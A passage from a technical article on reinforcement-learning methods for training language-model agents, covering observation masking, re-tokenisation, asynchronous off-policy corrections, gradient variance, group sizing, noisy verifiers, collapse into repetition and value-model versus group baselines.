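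Predicting observations helped the smaller model throughout, but it made the larger one do worse with a single attempt and better with many. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues found that training on the agent's tokens alone made a model worse at predicting terminal output than it was before fine-tuning. The outputs of the models trained to predict observations (ActObs) stayed more varied during GRPO, which may explain why these models gained more from repeated attempts.

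*ECHO* (2026) keeps the policy gradient on the agent's tokens and adds a separate loss for predicting the observations during reinforcement learning. This takes little extra computation because the network has already computed those probabilities. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, adding this loss after ordinary fine-tuning raised the smaller model's success per attempt only from 5.6% to 5.9%, and lowered the larger model's from 12.3% to 9.6%.

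These results are consistent with those from Search-R1. Unmasked reinforcement learning multiplies the observation terms by the advantage, so a failed episode trains the model to assign a lower probability to the tool's real output. ActObs and ECHO train the model to predict the real output whether the episode succeeded or failed.

### When the same text becomes different tokens

Even the model's own tokens can change if they are converted to text and back before training. In the vocabulary of the Qwen2.5 models, "The" is one token, but "T" and "he" are tokens too. If the model generates "T" followed by "he", converting the text back into tokens will produce the single token "The". The update then adjusts the probability of a token that the model did not generate.

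This happens because many harnesses exchange text with the model. *Polar* (2026), which describes a system for training agents inside existing harnesses, notes that model interfaces often return text or structured tool calls without the original tokens. *GLM-5* adds that re-tokenising can change whitespace, special markers and where a text is cut off. Rewards and advantages may then be attached to the wrong steps.

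GLM-5 addresses this with a gateway between the harness and the model. The gateway intercepts every request for text and records the identifier of each token the model generates. The harness can keep using text, while the training program uses the recorded identifiers.

Tokens can also change between turns, because the harness sends the conversation back as text and the inference server may tokenise the earlier turns differently before the model continues. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) points out that if the original tokens are restored afterwards, the training program evaluates the next response under a different prompt from the one the model received. The system in *ProRL Agent* (2026) avoids this by sending the model the original token IDs at every turn and tokenising only new messages, such as observations.

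Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how much an update changes when the same text is tokenized differently. They split some tokens in two, leaving the text and the reward unchanged. For a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 56% as far as replacing the whole batch with different episodes. The shifts also tended to go in the same direction from batch to batch, so they could add up over training.

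Ordinary re-tokenising changes far fewer tokens, though. When Dong and Qin converted generated answers to text and back, at most 0.08% of the tokens changed. They also compared training on maths answers with and without a tenth of the tokens split. The unsplit version ended with higher accuracy in 14 of 18 pairs of runs, but the average difference was too uncertain to rule out no effect. An agent's harness may change more tokens than ordinary re-tokenising does, for example by reformatting a tool call. Keeping the token identifiers is an easy precaution either way.

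### Episodes that span several versions of the model

One attempt at the empty-table bug may take five turns and another sixty. If training waits for the slowest attempt in each batch, most of the hardware sits idle. GLM-5's team therefore generates episodes on one set of processors and trains on another. The training program updates the weights whenever enough episodes have finished, and after every few updates it sends the new weights to the inference engine (the software that generates text).

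This *asynchronous* training saves a lot of time, but the episodes are off-policy because an older version of the policy, or several versions, generated them. Suppose the agent searches for "export" under version 12 of the weights, writes its edit under version 15, and submits. The episode then enters an update that starts from version 16. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios*, split such a lag into the part that builds up during the episode (three versions here) and the part that builds up after it (one version). They found that the model's uncertainty and the importance ratios both jump when the weights change mid-episode, because the new weights have to continue text they didn't produce.

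An update that ignores the lag has a systematic bias, and more data from the same old versions doesn't remove it.

### Why two engines disagree

Even with identical weights, the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang generate text quickly, while separate software such as Megatron computes the gradients, and the two may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. The gap can be larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, because a tiny numerical difference can change which parts are used.

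Rare tokens make the problem worse. If the engines give probabilities of 0.500 and 0.501, the ratio is almost 1. If they give 0.001 and 0.002, the absolute difference is the same, but the ratio is 2 or 0.5, depending on which engine's probability is the numerator.

For each new token, GLM-5's attention mechanism selects the 2,048 earlier entries that seem most relevant. Fast versions of this selection step could give different results for the same input. When the GLM-5 team used them in training, performance dropped drastically after a few updates and the outputs lost their variety. The team switched to a slightly slower version that always gives the same result for the same input.

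Zhao and colleagues measured the combined damage by running GRPO both synchronously and asynchronously. Asynchronous training lowered the score from 38.6% to 28.9% on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, and from 96.1% to 60.7% on school maths problems with tools.

### Clipping and masking a token with a ratio of 1.4

The inference engine can record each token's probability as it generates the token. Dividing the current probability, as computed by the training engine, by this recorded value gives an importance ratio that covers both gaps. Write $\mu_{\text{old}}$ for the recorded probability and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the probability that the training engine would have given with the same old weights. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, split the ratio as follows:

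$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{engine mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

Suppose the inference engine gave a token in the agent's edit a probability of 0.10 when generating it, and the token's probability is now 0.14. The ratio is 1.4. With the old weights, the training engine would have given the token 0.11, so the mismatch is 0.11/0.10 = 1.10 and the staleness is 0.14/0.11 ≈ 1.27.

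Ordinary PPO clipping uses only the ratio of 1.4. With an upper limit of 1.28, the token contributes nothing to the update if its advantage is positive. If its advantage is negative, PPO still lowers its probability and multiplies its gradient by the ratio, with no upper limit. A rare token with a ratio of 50 would get fifty times its normal weight, and a few such tokens could dominate the update.

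IcePop, a 2025 technique, checks the engine mismatch separately from staleness. GLM-5's reasoning stage uses a version that drops a token if its mismatch is below 0.5 or above 2, regardless of the sign of its advantage. For the remaining tokens, it multiplies PPO's clipped term by the mismatch, and the clipping applies only to staleness. The example token passes both checks because its mismatch of 1.10 is between 0.5 and 2, and its staleness ratio of 1.27 is just under the clipping limit of 1.28.

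This requires $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and in asynchronous training the old weights may be gone by the time a long episode arrives. For its agentic stage, GLM-5's team therefore went back to the single ratio $r_t$ of the current probability to the recorded one, but cut it off on both sides:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(r_t)\,\hat{A}_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\big], \qquad f(r) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } 1-\epsilon_\ell < r < 1+\epsilon_h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

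With the limits from the reasoning stage, 0.8 and 1.28, this *double-sided masking* drops the example token even if its advantage is negative.

| Method | What it compares with its limits | If the advantage is positive | If the advantage is negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO clipping with recorded probabilities | 1.4 | No effect | Lowers the token's probability |
| IcePop with PPO clipping | 1.10 and 1.27 | Raises the token's probability | Lowers the token's probability |
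| GLM-5's double-sided masking | 1.4 | No effect | No effect |

The second and last rows differ because the single ratio includes the engine mismatch. Double-sided masking also removes PPO's correction of tokens whose probability has moved the wrong way, such as a token from a failed episode that has become more likely since the agent wrote it. GLM-5's team accepts this to make training more stable and avoid storing old weights.

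The team also discards whole episodes that are too old. It records every version of the weights that contributed to an episode and compares the oldest with the current one. With a maximum lag of three versions, it would discard the episode that began under version 12 at version 16, even though the last turns are only one version old. Long episodes are the most likely to exceed the limit, so a strict limit would probably reduce training on the slowest tasks.

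### One ratio for the whole episode

A token's ratio measures how much its own probability has changed, but not how much the policy's chance of reaching that point in the episode has changed. Multiplying all the tokens' ratios together would correct for the whole episode, but the product varies wildly. If each of 2,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is over 400 million.

GSPO avoids this with its single ratio, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

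$$\rho_{\text{seq}} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}\Big)$$

For the 2,000 tokens above, GSPO's ratio for the whole episode is 1.01. If one token has a ratio of 50 and the others have a ratio of 1, the episode's ratio is about 1.002. Every token then gets a weight of 1.002, so that token can't dominate the update. But GSPO can't remove that token alone, because it keeps or drops whole episodes.

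For an agent, this could mean dropping the useful last turns because the first ones are stale. Token-level methods such as IcePop and double-sided masking would keep the last turns, but they don't correct for the stale turns that led to them.

### Recovering the missing probabilities

Guan and colleagues object to using one limit for both engine mismatch and staleness. Engine mismatch is a numerical error, so a large deviation is suspect in either direction. Staleness partly reflects what the policy has learned, so PPO's one-sided rule suits it better. A single limit either slows learning if it is strict or lets numerical errors through if it is loose.

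Some developers who want separate limits estimate $\pi_{\text{old}}$ by interpolating between the recorded and current probabilities. Guan and colleagues show that this adds no information. Halfway between 0.10 and 0.14 on a logarithmic scale is 0.118, so the mismatch and the staleness both come out at 1.18. The true values in the example were 1.10 and 1.27, but the interpolation would give the same result whatever they were. Separate limits on the two estimates therefore amount to a different limit on the original ratio of 1.4.

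There are three ways to get the exact value:

- Keep copies of the old weights and reload them when an episode arrives.
- Run a second model that computes the old probabilities while training continues.
- Pause generation before each update and compute the probabilities for the unfinished episodes while the old weights are still loaded.

PPO-EWMA instead computes the probabilities with a moving average of recent weights. Guan and colleagues compared it with exact recovery from stored weights on customer-service, delivery and in-store tasks, allowing a lag of at most three versions. Averaged over the five test sets, a 30-billion-parameter model succeeded on 47.8% of attempts with stored weights, 46.9% with the moving average, 43.1% with interpolation and 42.3% with whatever weights the training engine had available. The stored copies took 76 GB of memory and 150 seconds of extra time, compared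 with 15 GB and 34 seconds for the moving average.

### Should every token have the same limit?

Zhao and colleagues disagree with both camps. They argue that a method built on a single old policy doesn't fit an episode generated by several versions of the policy, although two of the exact methods above, stored copies and pausing, can in principle recover the right version for each token.

Their other objection is to fixed limits. Where the model is choosing among many plausible tokens, probabilities naturally shift a good deal between versions, and a ratio of 1.4 may be ordinary. Where the model was almost certain, the same ratio more likely comes from a numerical error on a rare token. Their method, ENTR, keeps a token only if

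$$\frac{(\log r_t)^2}{H_t + \epsilon} \le \tau,$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's distribution at that point, $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $\tau$ sets the overall strictness. The limit therefore widens where the model is uncertain. PPO clipping still applies to the tokens that remain.

| Training | Rule for dropping tokens | BrowseComp-Plus | School maths with tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
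| Synchronous GRPO | None | 38.6% | 96.1% |
| Asynchronous GRPO | None | 28.9% | 60.7% |
| IcePop | Ratio outside a fixed range | 32.5% | 65.0% |
| M2PO | Largest deviations in the batch, until the average is small enough | 33.7% | 95.3% |
| ENTR | Deviation too large for the entropy | 37.3% | 95.7% |

ENTR came closest to synchronous training on both tasks, but M2PO nearly matched it in maths without using entropy. For the IcePop row, Zhao and colleagues applied the fixed range to the full ratio, so their version resembles GLM-5's double-sided masking more than the original IcePop, which checks only engine mismatch. Their version's poor result in maths is evidence against a single fixed range, but it doesn't show how well separate limits would have done with the exact old probabilities.

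## Why is the training signal noisy, and what reduces the noise?

Each update estimates the policy gradient from a sample of episodes, often a few hundred. Another sample would have given a different estimate, and the weights move along the error in the estimate as well as along the true gradient. The estimate varies for four reasons:

1. The batch contains some tasks and not others.
2. The policy samples its tokens at random, so attempts at the same task differ.
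3. The environment can respond differently to the same action, as when a search engine times out.
4. The verifier can be wrong, for example because a test sometimes fails on a correct patch.

The law of total variance separates the effect of the tasks from everything else. With $x$ for the task,

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid x]\big)}_{\text{between tasks}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid x)\big]}_{\text{within tasks}}.$$

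Suppose the policy solves half of the tasks 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. The overall success rate is 30%, so the variance of a single reward is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Each success rate is 0.2 away from the average, so the between-task part is 0.2² = 0.04. The within-task part is 0.17, the average of the variances for the two groups of tasks, 0.09 and 0.25.

The policy's sampling, the environment and the verifier all contribute to that 0.17. To measure each contribution, a developer would have to repeat parts of an episode, because the rewards alone aren't enough to separate them. Running the hidden tests several times on the same patch shows how often the verifier's result changes, and replaying the agent's commands in fresh containers shows how much the environment adds.

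### One reward for thousands of tokens

Policy-gradient methods multiply the gradient of every token in an episode by a number that comes from the final reward. Let $z_t$ be the derivative of token $t$'s log-probability with respect to one of the weights, and let $A$ be the episode's advantage. The episode then contributes $A \sum_t z_t$. Whatever came before it, each $z_t$ averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline has no effect on average. The products of different $z_t$ therefore cancel out, and their variances add up. If most single tokens have little influence on the result, then for an episode of $T$ tokens

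$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(A \sum_t z_t\Big) \approx \mathbb{E}[A^2] \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[z_t^2],$$

which grows in proportion to $T$. The useful part of the gradient grows only if the extra tokens matter.

In the toy version of the empty-table bug, where one choice decides the result, the gradient had a mean of 0.1875 and, with a baseline, a variance of 0.047. About five episodes are enough to bring the standard error down to half the mean. If the episode also includes 100 choices that depend on the same weight but don't affect the result, each adds 0.1875 × 0.1875 ≈ 0.035 to the variance and nothing to the mean. The variance rises to 3.56, and the same precision takes about 400 episodes.

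Dividing by length, as GRPO does, doesn't help because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor. Real episodes are less extreme than the toy example because a token to which the policy gives a probability of 99.9% adds almost no variance. The noise therefore depends more on the number of real choices than on the number of tokens.

The first remedy Shen and colleagues derive is to credit each action only with the rewards that come after it. An action can't affect earlier rewards, so leaving them out reduces noise in the training signal without changing its average. This doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end of the episode, because there are no earlier rewards to leave out. Training then needs a better baseline, a signal for individual steps, or more episodes.

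### More tasks or more attempts?

If the budget allows 128 episodes per update, how should a developer divide them? Take $N$ tasks with $G$ independent episodes each. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the expected gradient from task to task, and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance of a single episode's gradient within a task. Averaging over the group divides the within-task variance by $G$, and averaging over the tasks divides everything by $N$:

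$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar g) = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/G}{N} = \frac{G\,\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{N G}$$

With $NG$ fixed, the within-task part is the same however the developer divides the budget, but the between-task part grows with $G$. This favours using as many tasks as possible, with one attempt at each. Eight attempts at one bug are partly redundant because they all give information about the same bug.

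But methods such as GRPO and RLOO need the group for their baseline. RLOO estimates the baseline from the other $G-1$ episodes, and the error in that estimate multiplies the within-task variance by $G/(G-1)$. The within-task part for each task is then $\sigma_w^2/(G-1)$, which agrees with the formula in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). For a fixed budget, the total is now smallest at

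$$G = 1 + \frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_b}.$$

The table shows the variance for a budget of 128 episodes when $\sigma_w = 3\sigma_b$, in units of $\sigma_b^2$.

| Tasks × attempts | With a perfect baseline | With a baseline from the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 × 1 | 0.078 | Impossible |
| 64 × 2 | 0.086 | 0.156 |
| 32 × 4 | 0.102 | 0.125 |
| 16 × 8 | 0.133 | 0.143 |
| 8 × 16 | 0.195 | 0.200 |

Longer episodes increase $\sigma_w$, so they should favour larger groups.

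Experiments give mixed results on whether to use more attempts per starting position or more positions. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on simple games and varied the number of attempts per position while keeping the batch size fixed. Models trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, were also tested on Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid. They succeeded there 21.5% of the time after training with four attempts per position, 18.0% with 32, and 12.5% with one or two. The number of attempts made almost no difference on Sokoban itself. With 256 test positions, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so only the drop at one and two attempts is clear.

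Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, found a slight advantage for larger groups, meaning more answers per problem. With 128 answers per update, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on random maths problems reached 40.9% with 32 problems and four answers each, and 41.6% with four problems and 32 answers each. Koyluoglu attributes this to small groups too often producing no signal.

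### Groups that teach nothing

When every episode in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero. If the policy solves a task with probability $p$, all $G$ episodes pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of such a tie is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
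| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 25% | 32% | 10% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The formula is symmetric, so a task the policy solves 95% of the time ties as often as one it solves 5% of the time.

Before training, Koyluoglu's model failed all eight attempts on 34.3% of the 37,970 problems and succeeded on all eight for 17.1%. During training on random problems, the share of tied groups, in which every answer earned the same reward, was 62% with four answers per problem, 48% with eight, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. Each doubling of the group size doubled the number of answers generated per problem but removed only about a fifth of the ties, because most ties came from problems that the model almost never or almost always solved.

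Filtering tasks by difficulty before training is another remedy, and it takes less compute. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, a study of models that use tools to solve problems, ran the starting model eight times on each of 30,000 problems and discarded those it always or never solved. For a 7-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on the full set, the researchers also chose a mix of difficulties to suit its ability, and its reward began to rise. In its reasoning stage, *GLM-5* used harder problems, keeping those that the previous model, GLM-4.7, solved rarely or not at all but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could solve.

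A filter applied once goes out of date as the policy improves. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *DAPO* that groups with only correct answers became more common during training, so fewer groups contributed to each update and the gradient became noisier. Their *dynamic sampling* discards groups whose answers all receive the same reward and generates new ones until the batch is full. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition maths, adding their changes to GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single addition. Since the other changes were already in place, the experiment doesn't show how much dynamic sampling would help alone.

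The method generates more answers per update, but Yu and colleagues reached the same score in less time because they needed fewer updates. In their set-up, generation lasted until the slowest answers finished, and the extra answers could run at the same time. Asynchronous agent training leaves less hardware idle, so there is less spare capacity for the extra work, and each discarded episode also uses a container and a test run.

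Koyluoglu's method, the Thompson-sampled curriculum (TSC), tries to predict ties before generating anything. It sorts the problems into nine bins by how often the untrained model solved them in eight tries, and keeps a running estimate of how much the rewards vary in each bin. To fill each place in the batch, it draws a random value around each bin's estimate and takes a problem from the bin with the highest draw. The estimate for an unused bin becomes less certain over time, so the method eventually tries that bin again.

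The table compares these methods with eight problems and eight answers each. The untrained model scored 37.5%.

| Choice of problems | Tied groups in the updates | Answers generated per update | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 46% | 64 | 40.2% |
| Filtered once before training | 18% | 64 | 41.2% |
| TSC | 11% | 64 | 42.3% |
| Dynamic sampling | 0% | 137 | 42.5% |

Dynamic sampling discarded about half of its groups and needed 2.1 times as many answers per update as TSC to reach about the same accuracy. But this comparison excludes TSC's initial sorting of the problems. Sorting all 37,970 problems with eight answers each takes about 304,000 answers, 19 times the 16,000 in a whole TSC run. This is worthwhile if many runs share the results, as Koyluoglu's did, or if the developer sorts only part of the pool. For a single run on slow agent tasks, dynamic sampling might take less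 compute.

Fewer ties also don't guarantee better learning. Across ten ways of dividing the budget, the share of tied groups that TSC removed did not correlate with its gain in accuracy. With four problems and four answers each, TSC removed 55% of tied groups and did 1.4 points worse than random choice, while with 32 problems and four answers each, it removed 57% and did 2.1 points better. The variety of difficulties within each update predicted the gain much better ($r = 0.88$), but when Koyluoglu increased that variety directly, accuracy rose by much less than this relationship implied.

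*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling biases training towards medium-difficulty tasks because it discards most groups for hard ones. With eight attempts, a task with a 5% success rate produces both right and wrong answers only 34% of the time. Plain GRPO has the same bias, because groups whose attempts all get the same reward contribute nothing there either. Dynamic sampling replaces those groups without changing how much hard tasks count relative to medium ones. The bias comes from the fixed group size. *Reinforce-Ada* instead keeps sampling a task until it has enough right and wrong answers or reaches a limit.

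Minimizing variance leads to almost the opposite advice. If task $i$ gets $n_i$ attempts, its gradient estimate has variance $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, and *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) shows that the total variance is smallest when $n_i$ is proportional to $\sigma_i$. The method substitutes $p(1-p)$ for $\sigma_i$, so if a task with a 50% success rate and one with a 5% success rate share 16 attempts, the first gets about 13. The hard task has low variance because nearly all of its attempts fail, but for the same reason the policy needs many attempts to learn anything from it. A developer who wants the agent to solve new tasks may have to accept a noisier gradient.

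### Crashes, flaky tests and changing websites

Some failures have nothing to do with the policy. Suppose two of the six failed attempts at the empty-table bug failed because their containers crashed. If both received a reward of 0, the update would discourage whatever the agent had been doing when the container crashed.

*GLM-5* describes a system that records why each episode failed and excludes those in which the environment broke down. If more than half of the group is valid, the system fills the gaps by repeating valid episodes. Otherwise it drops the whole group. In the example, six valid episodes remain, so two of them would appear twice. Repetition keeps the group at its normal size but adds no information, and it gives the repeated episodes double weight. The rule also depends on identifying the cause of each failure correctly. If the agent's own command used up all the memory, excluding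 the crash would remove a penalty that the policy should have received.

Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to solve maths problems by running code. As well as tied groups, they dropped every failed episode in which all the tool calls had returned errors. The size of the gradient fluctuated less than with a method that filters only by format, and accuracy was higher. But code can fail because the model wrote it badly, and dropping those episodes removes training signal that could help the model write better code.

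A website change doesn't distort the comparison between attempts in a group if they all see the same change. If a shop runs out of a product before the first attempt starts, the whole group does worse, and subtracting the group mean removes the effect. If the product sells out halfway through, early attempts pass and late ones fail, and the update reinforces the early attempts as if they were more skillful.

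Flaky tests can be described with two error rates. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a correct episode fails the tests and $\gamma$ the chance that an incorrect one passes. If the errors are random, a task with a true success rate of $p$ has an apparent success rate of

$$\tilde p = (1-\alpha)\,p + \gamma\,(1-p) = \gamma + (1-\alpha-\gamma)\,p.$$

The gradient of $\tilde p$ is the gradient of $p$ multiplied by $1-\alpha-\gamma$. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the gradient shrinks by 15% but keeps its direction, so the policy still improves at the task, only more slowly. If $\alpha + \gamma$ were greater than 1, the gradient would reverse and training would make the policy worse.

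Random errors do more damage on tasks where every attempt should get the same reward. If the policy can never solve a task and the false-pass rate is $\gamma = 0.05$, about a third of its groups of eight will contain a false pass. There is usually only one, and GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65. Dynamic sampling, which drops groups whose rewards are all equal, would discard the correctly graded groups and keep the ones with a false pass.

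### Adding reward noise on purpose

Several teams have measured the effect of noise by corrupting a reliable verifier by known amounts. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and averaged its score over six benchmarks and three runs.

| Errors added to the reward | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 48.4 |
| 5% of correct answers marked wrong | 48.2 |
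| 10% of correct answers marked wrong | 47.8 |
| 5% of wrong answers marked correct | 47.6 |
| 10% of wrong answers marked correct | 46.8 |

The losses are small, and false passes cause losses about three times as large as false failures do. Both kinds of error shrink the signal equally under the formula above, but when a task has more wrong answers than right ones, false passes corrupt more of the rewards and increase their variance.

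*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) used unit tests for code and varied both the rate and the structure of the errors, from independent errors in each test result to errors that corrupted all the results or none. Structure matters because flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. But the experiments drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so mistakes could average out over training. They didn't model a test suite that always misses the same bugs.

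*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, which permanent errors may explain. It found that the "noisy" dataset in an earlier demonstration of robustness contained many correct answers. With truly wrong answers in the data, performance suffered, and dynamic sampling did no better than plain GRPO. A wrong stored answer rewards the same mistake every time, so more episodes measure the wrong target more precisely, and GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts" (*Checking the Checkers*, 2026).

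*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the two error rates from a small set of checked examples and uses them to adjust the rewards. It applies the same two rates to every task, so it is better suited to a judge model that is equally unreliable on all tasks than to a collection of repositories where only a few have flaky tests.

The length limit can also cause reward errors. If an answer is cut off at the limit, scoring it as a failure penalizes reasoning that may have been sound. When Yu and colleagues left such answers out of the update, the AIME score rose from 30% to 36%. *Checking the Checkers* notes that this helps only when the limit is short. Agents that reach a cap on tool calls present the same problem, though some of them really are stuck in a loop.

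### Collapse into repetition

Noise can also come from the policy becoming less varied. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so later episodes are more alike, and those in the same group can more often all receive the same reward.

*RAGEN* was an early paper to describe this in agents. On Sokoban and a simple gambling game, models improved at first and then collapsed under both PPO and GRPO. Early in training on the gambling game, they reasoned in varied ways about which option might pay more. Later they repeated fixed phrases, which the paper calls the "Echo Trap". On WebShop, a simulated online store, a larger model kept improving.

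Warning signs often appeared before training collapsed. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards within groups dropped sharply around update 40, and the average reward collapsed around update 90. The size of the gradient spiked at about the time of the collapse, and training rarely recovered after such spikes. However, a falling spread is ambiguous because the spread also falls when the policy masters its tasks. In the gambling game, the spread was lowest around update 70, and the reward peaked 50 updates later.

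*RAGEN* then trained only on the tasks whose rewards varied most. Keeping 75% of the episodes delayed the collapse on Frozen Lake from update 100 to 140, and keeping 50% prevented it during the run. GRPO benefited less than PPO.

Falling entropy seemed a natural sign that a model's outputs were losing variety, and Yu and colleagues saw it fall quickly under plain GRPO. Raising the upper clipping limit kept entropy higher and added two points on AIME. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, the same change together with a gradual penalty for very long answers raised a 4-billion-parameter model's best AIME 2025 score with tools from 40.9% to 68.1%. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

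But high entropy doesn't show that training is healthy. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found models whose reasoning varied from attempt to attempt but hardly depended on the task, which they call *template collapse*. If $X$ is the input and $Z$ the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning $Z$ varies among attempts at the same task $X$, and the usual entropy metrics track this variation. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about the task. It can fall to zero while $H(Z \mid X)$ stays high, as when an agent has many ways of writing "let me look at the situation carefully" and uses them regardless of the task.

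One way to test whether reasoning responds to its task is to calculate its probability given each task in the batch. If it does respond, its own task should usually give the highest probability. With 64 tasks, reasoning that ignores the task would be matched to the right one only 1.6% of the time. During training, the share of correct matches fell well before the success rate did. Across runs, the best measure of this kind had a correlation of +0.39 with performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy, so it is a better warning sign than entropy but not a reliable predictor of performance.

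*RAGEN-2* attributes template collapse to low reward variance. When the rewards in a group barely differ, the part of the gradient that comes from the task nearly vanishes. The KL penalty and any entropy bonus stay at full strength, and they push the model in the same general direction whatever the task is. *RAGEN-2* tested this by sorting Sokoban puzzles by reward variance at each update and training four models, each on a different quarter of the puzzles. The models trained on the two high-variance quarters had success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for those trained on the two low-variance quarters.

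Filtering by reward variance raised the best Sokoban score under PPO from 12.9% to 28.9%. In a related test, it also cut the time per step by 26% to 41%, because fewer groups entered each update. Results elsewhere were less consistent. Under GRPO, filtering raised the Sokoban score by 9.0 points but lowered the Frozen Lake score by 3.0.

In Frozen Lake, making the ice more slippery, so that chance decided more of the agent's moves, lowered success rates with and without filtering. Filtering helped when up to half of the movement was random, but its advantage disappeared at 80% and above. At that level, rewards varied mostly because some attempts were lucky, so the filter was selecting tasks based on luck.

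## Should an episode be compared with its group or with a learned value model?

GRPO compares an episode with other attempts at the same task, while PPO compares it with a value model's prediction. Methods without a value model dominate current practice, according to the survey by Yang and colleagues, but long agent tasks have revived interest in value models. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) used group comparison to train GLM-5, released in February 2026, but switched to a value model for GLM-5.2 four months later.

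### What a group saves

Training a value model alongside the policy roughly doubles the memory required, according to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026). For a model like GLM-5.2, with 750 billion parameters, that is a lot of extra memory, and comparing each episode with its group avoids it.

A group mean also needs no training, and it tends to rise in the next group when the policy improves. The mean is a rough estimate, but its errors are random, while a value model can make the same error in every batch. Such repeated errors bias the update unless $\lambda = 1$.

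However, a group provides only one baseline for the whole episode, so the agent's last command gets the same baseline as its first search, even if the fix is almost certain to pass by then.

### Why long tasks don't suit groups

A group is complete only when its slowest attempt finishes. Suppose one attempt in ten at the bug takes over an hour and the rest take minutes. A group of eight then has a 57% chance of containing at least one slow attempt. In asynchronous training, the finished episodes wait while the weights keep changing, so they are more off-policy when they enter an update. If the developer limits the age of episodes, as GLM-5's team did, some may become too old to use before their group is complete.

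Groups also require an environment that can restart from the same state. A container can do this, but a real customer who asks an agent to rebook a flight won't repeat the request for every episode in the group.

A third problem comes from *context compaction*. When an episode outgrows the model's context, the harness replaces the earlier turns with a summary, and the agent continues from that. The episode becomes several pieces of training text, each with its own starting point. The third piece of one attempt might start from a nearly finished fix, while the third piece of another starts from a summary of two hours of wrong edits. Comparing their rewards is a poor way to judge the actions within either piece.

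Even the average becomes ambiguous, because it can be taken over attempts or over pieces. If each of the two passing attempts at the bug has two pieces and each of the six failures has five, there are 4 passing pieces and 30 failing ones. Averaging over pieces lowers the baseline from 0.25 to 0.12, only because the failures were longer. Averaging over attempts avoids this, but it still gives every piece the same baseline, wherever the piece starts. A value model can use the summary at the start of a piece to predict the chance of success from that point.

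Z.ai used GRPO for earlier GLM models but switched methods for GLM-5.2 because of compaction, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on long jobs such as deep research and complex debugging, and had to divide attempts into pieces that it couldn't easily average. The article describes the new method as PPO. More exactly, GLM-5.2's agentic training used Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO), which Hou and colleagues published in July 2026. SAO has PPO's value model but replaces its clipping with the double-sided masking from GLM-5, which drops any token whose probability has changed too much in either direction.

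### How SAO trains its value model

SAO attempts each task once, so a batch of 128 episodes covers 128 tasks, and each episode can be used for training as soon as it ends. Because SAO has no other attempts at the same task to compare with, the quality of the update depends heavily on the value model, and most of SAO's design is meant to make that model accurate.

Hou and colleagues first pretrain the value model, so that it can already predict rewards when the policy starts to change. They call the lack of such preparation a "major bottleneck", although they ran no experiment without it. During reinforcement learning, they update the value model twice for each policy update so that it can keep up with the changing policy.

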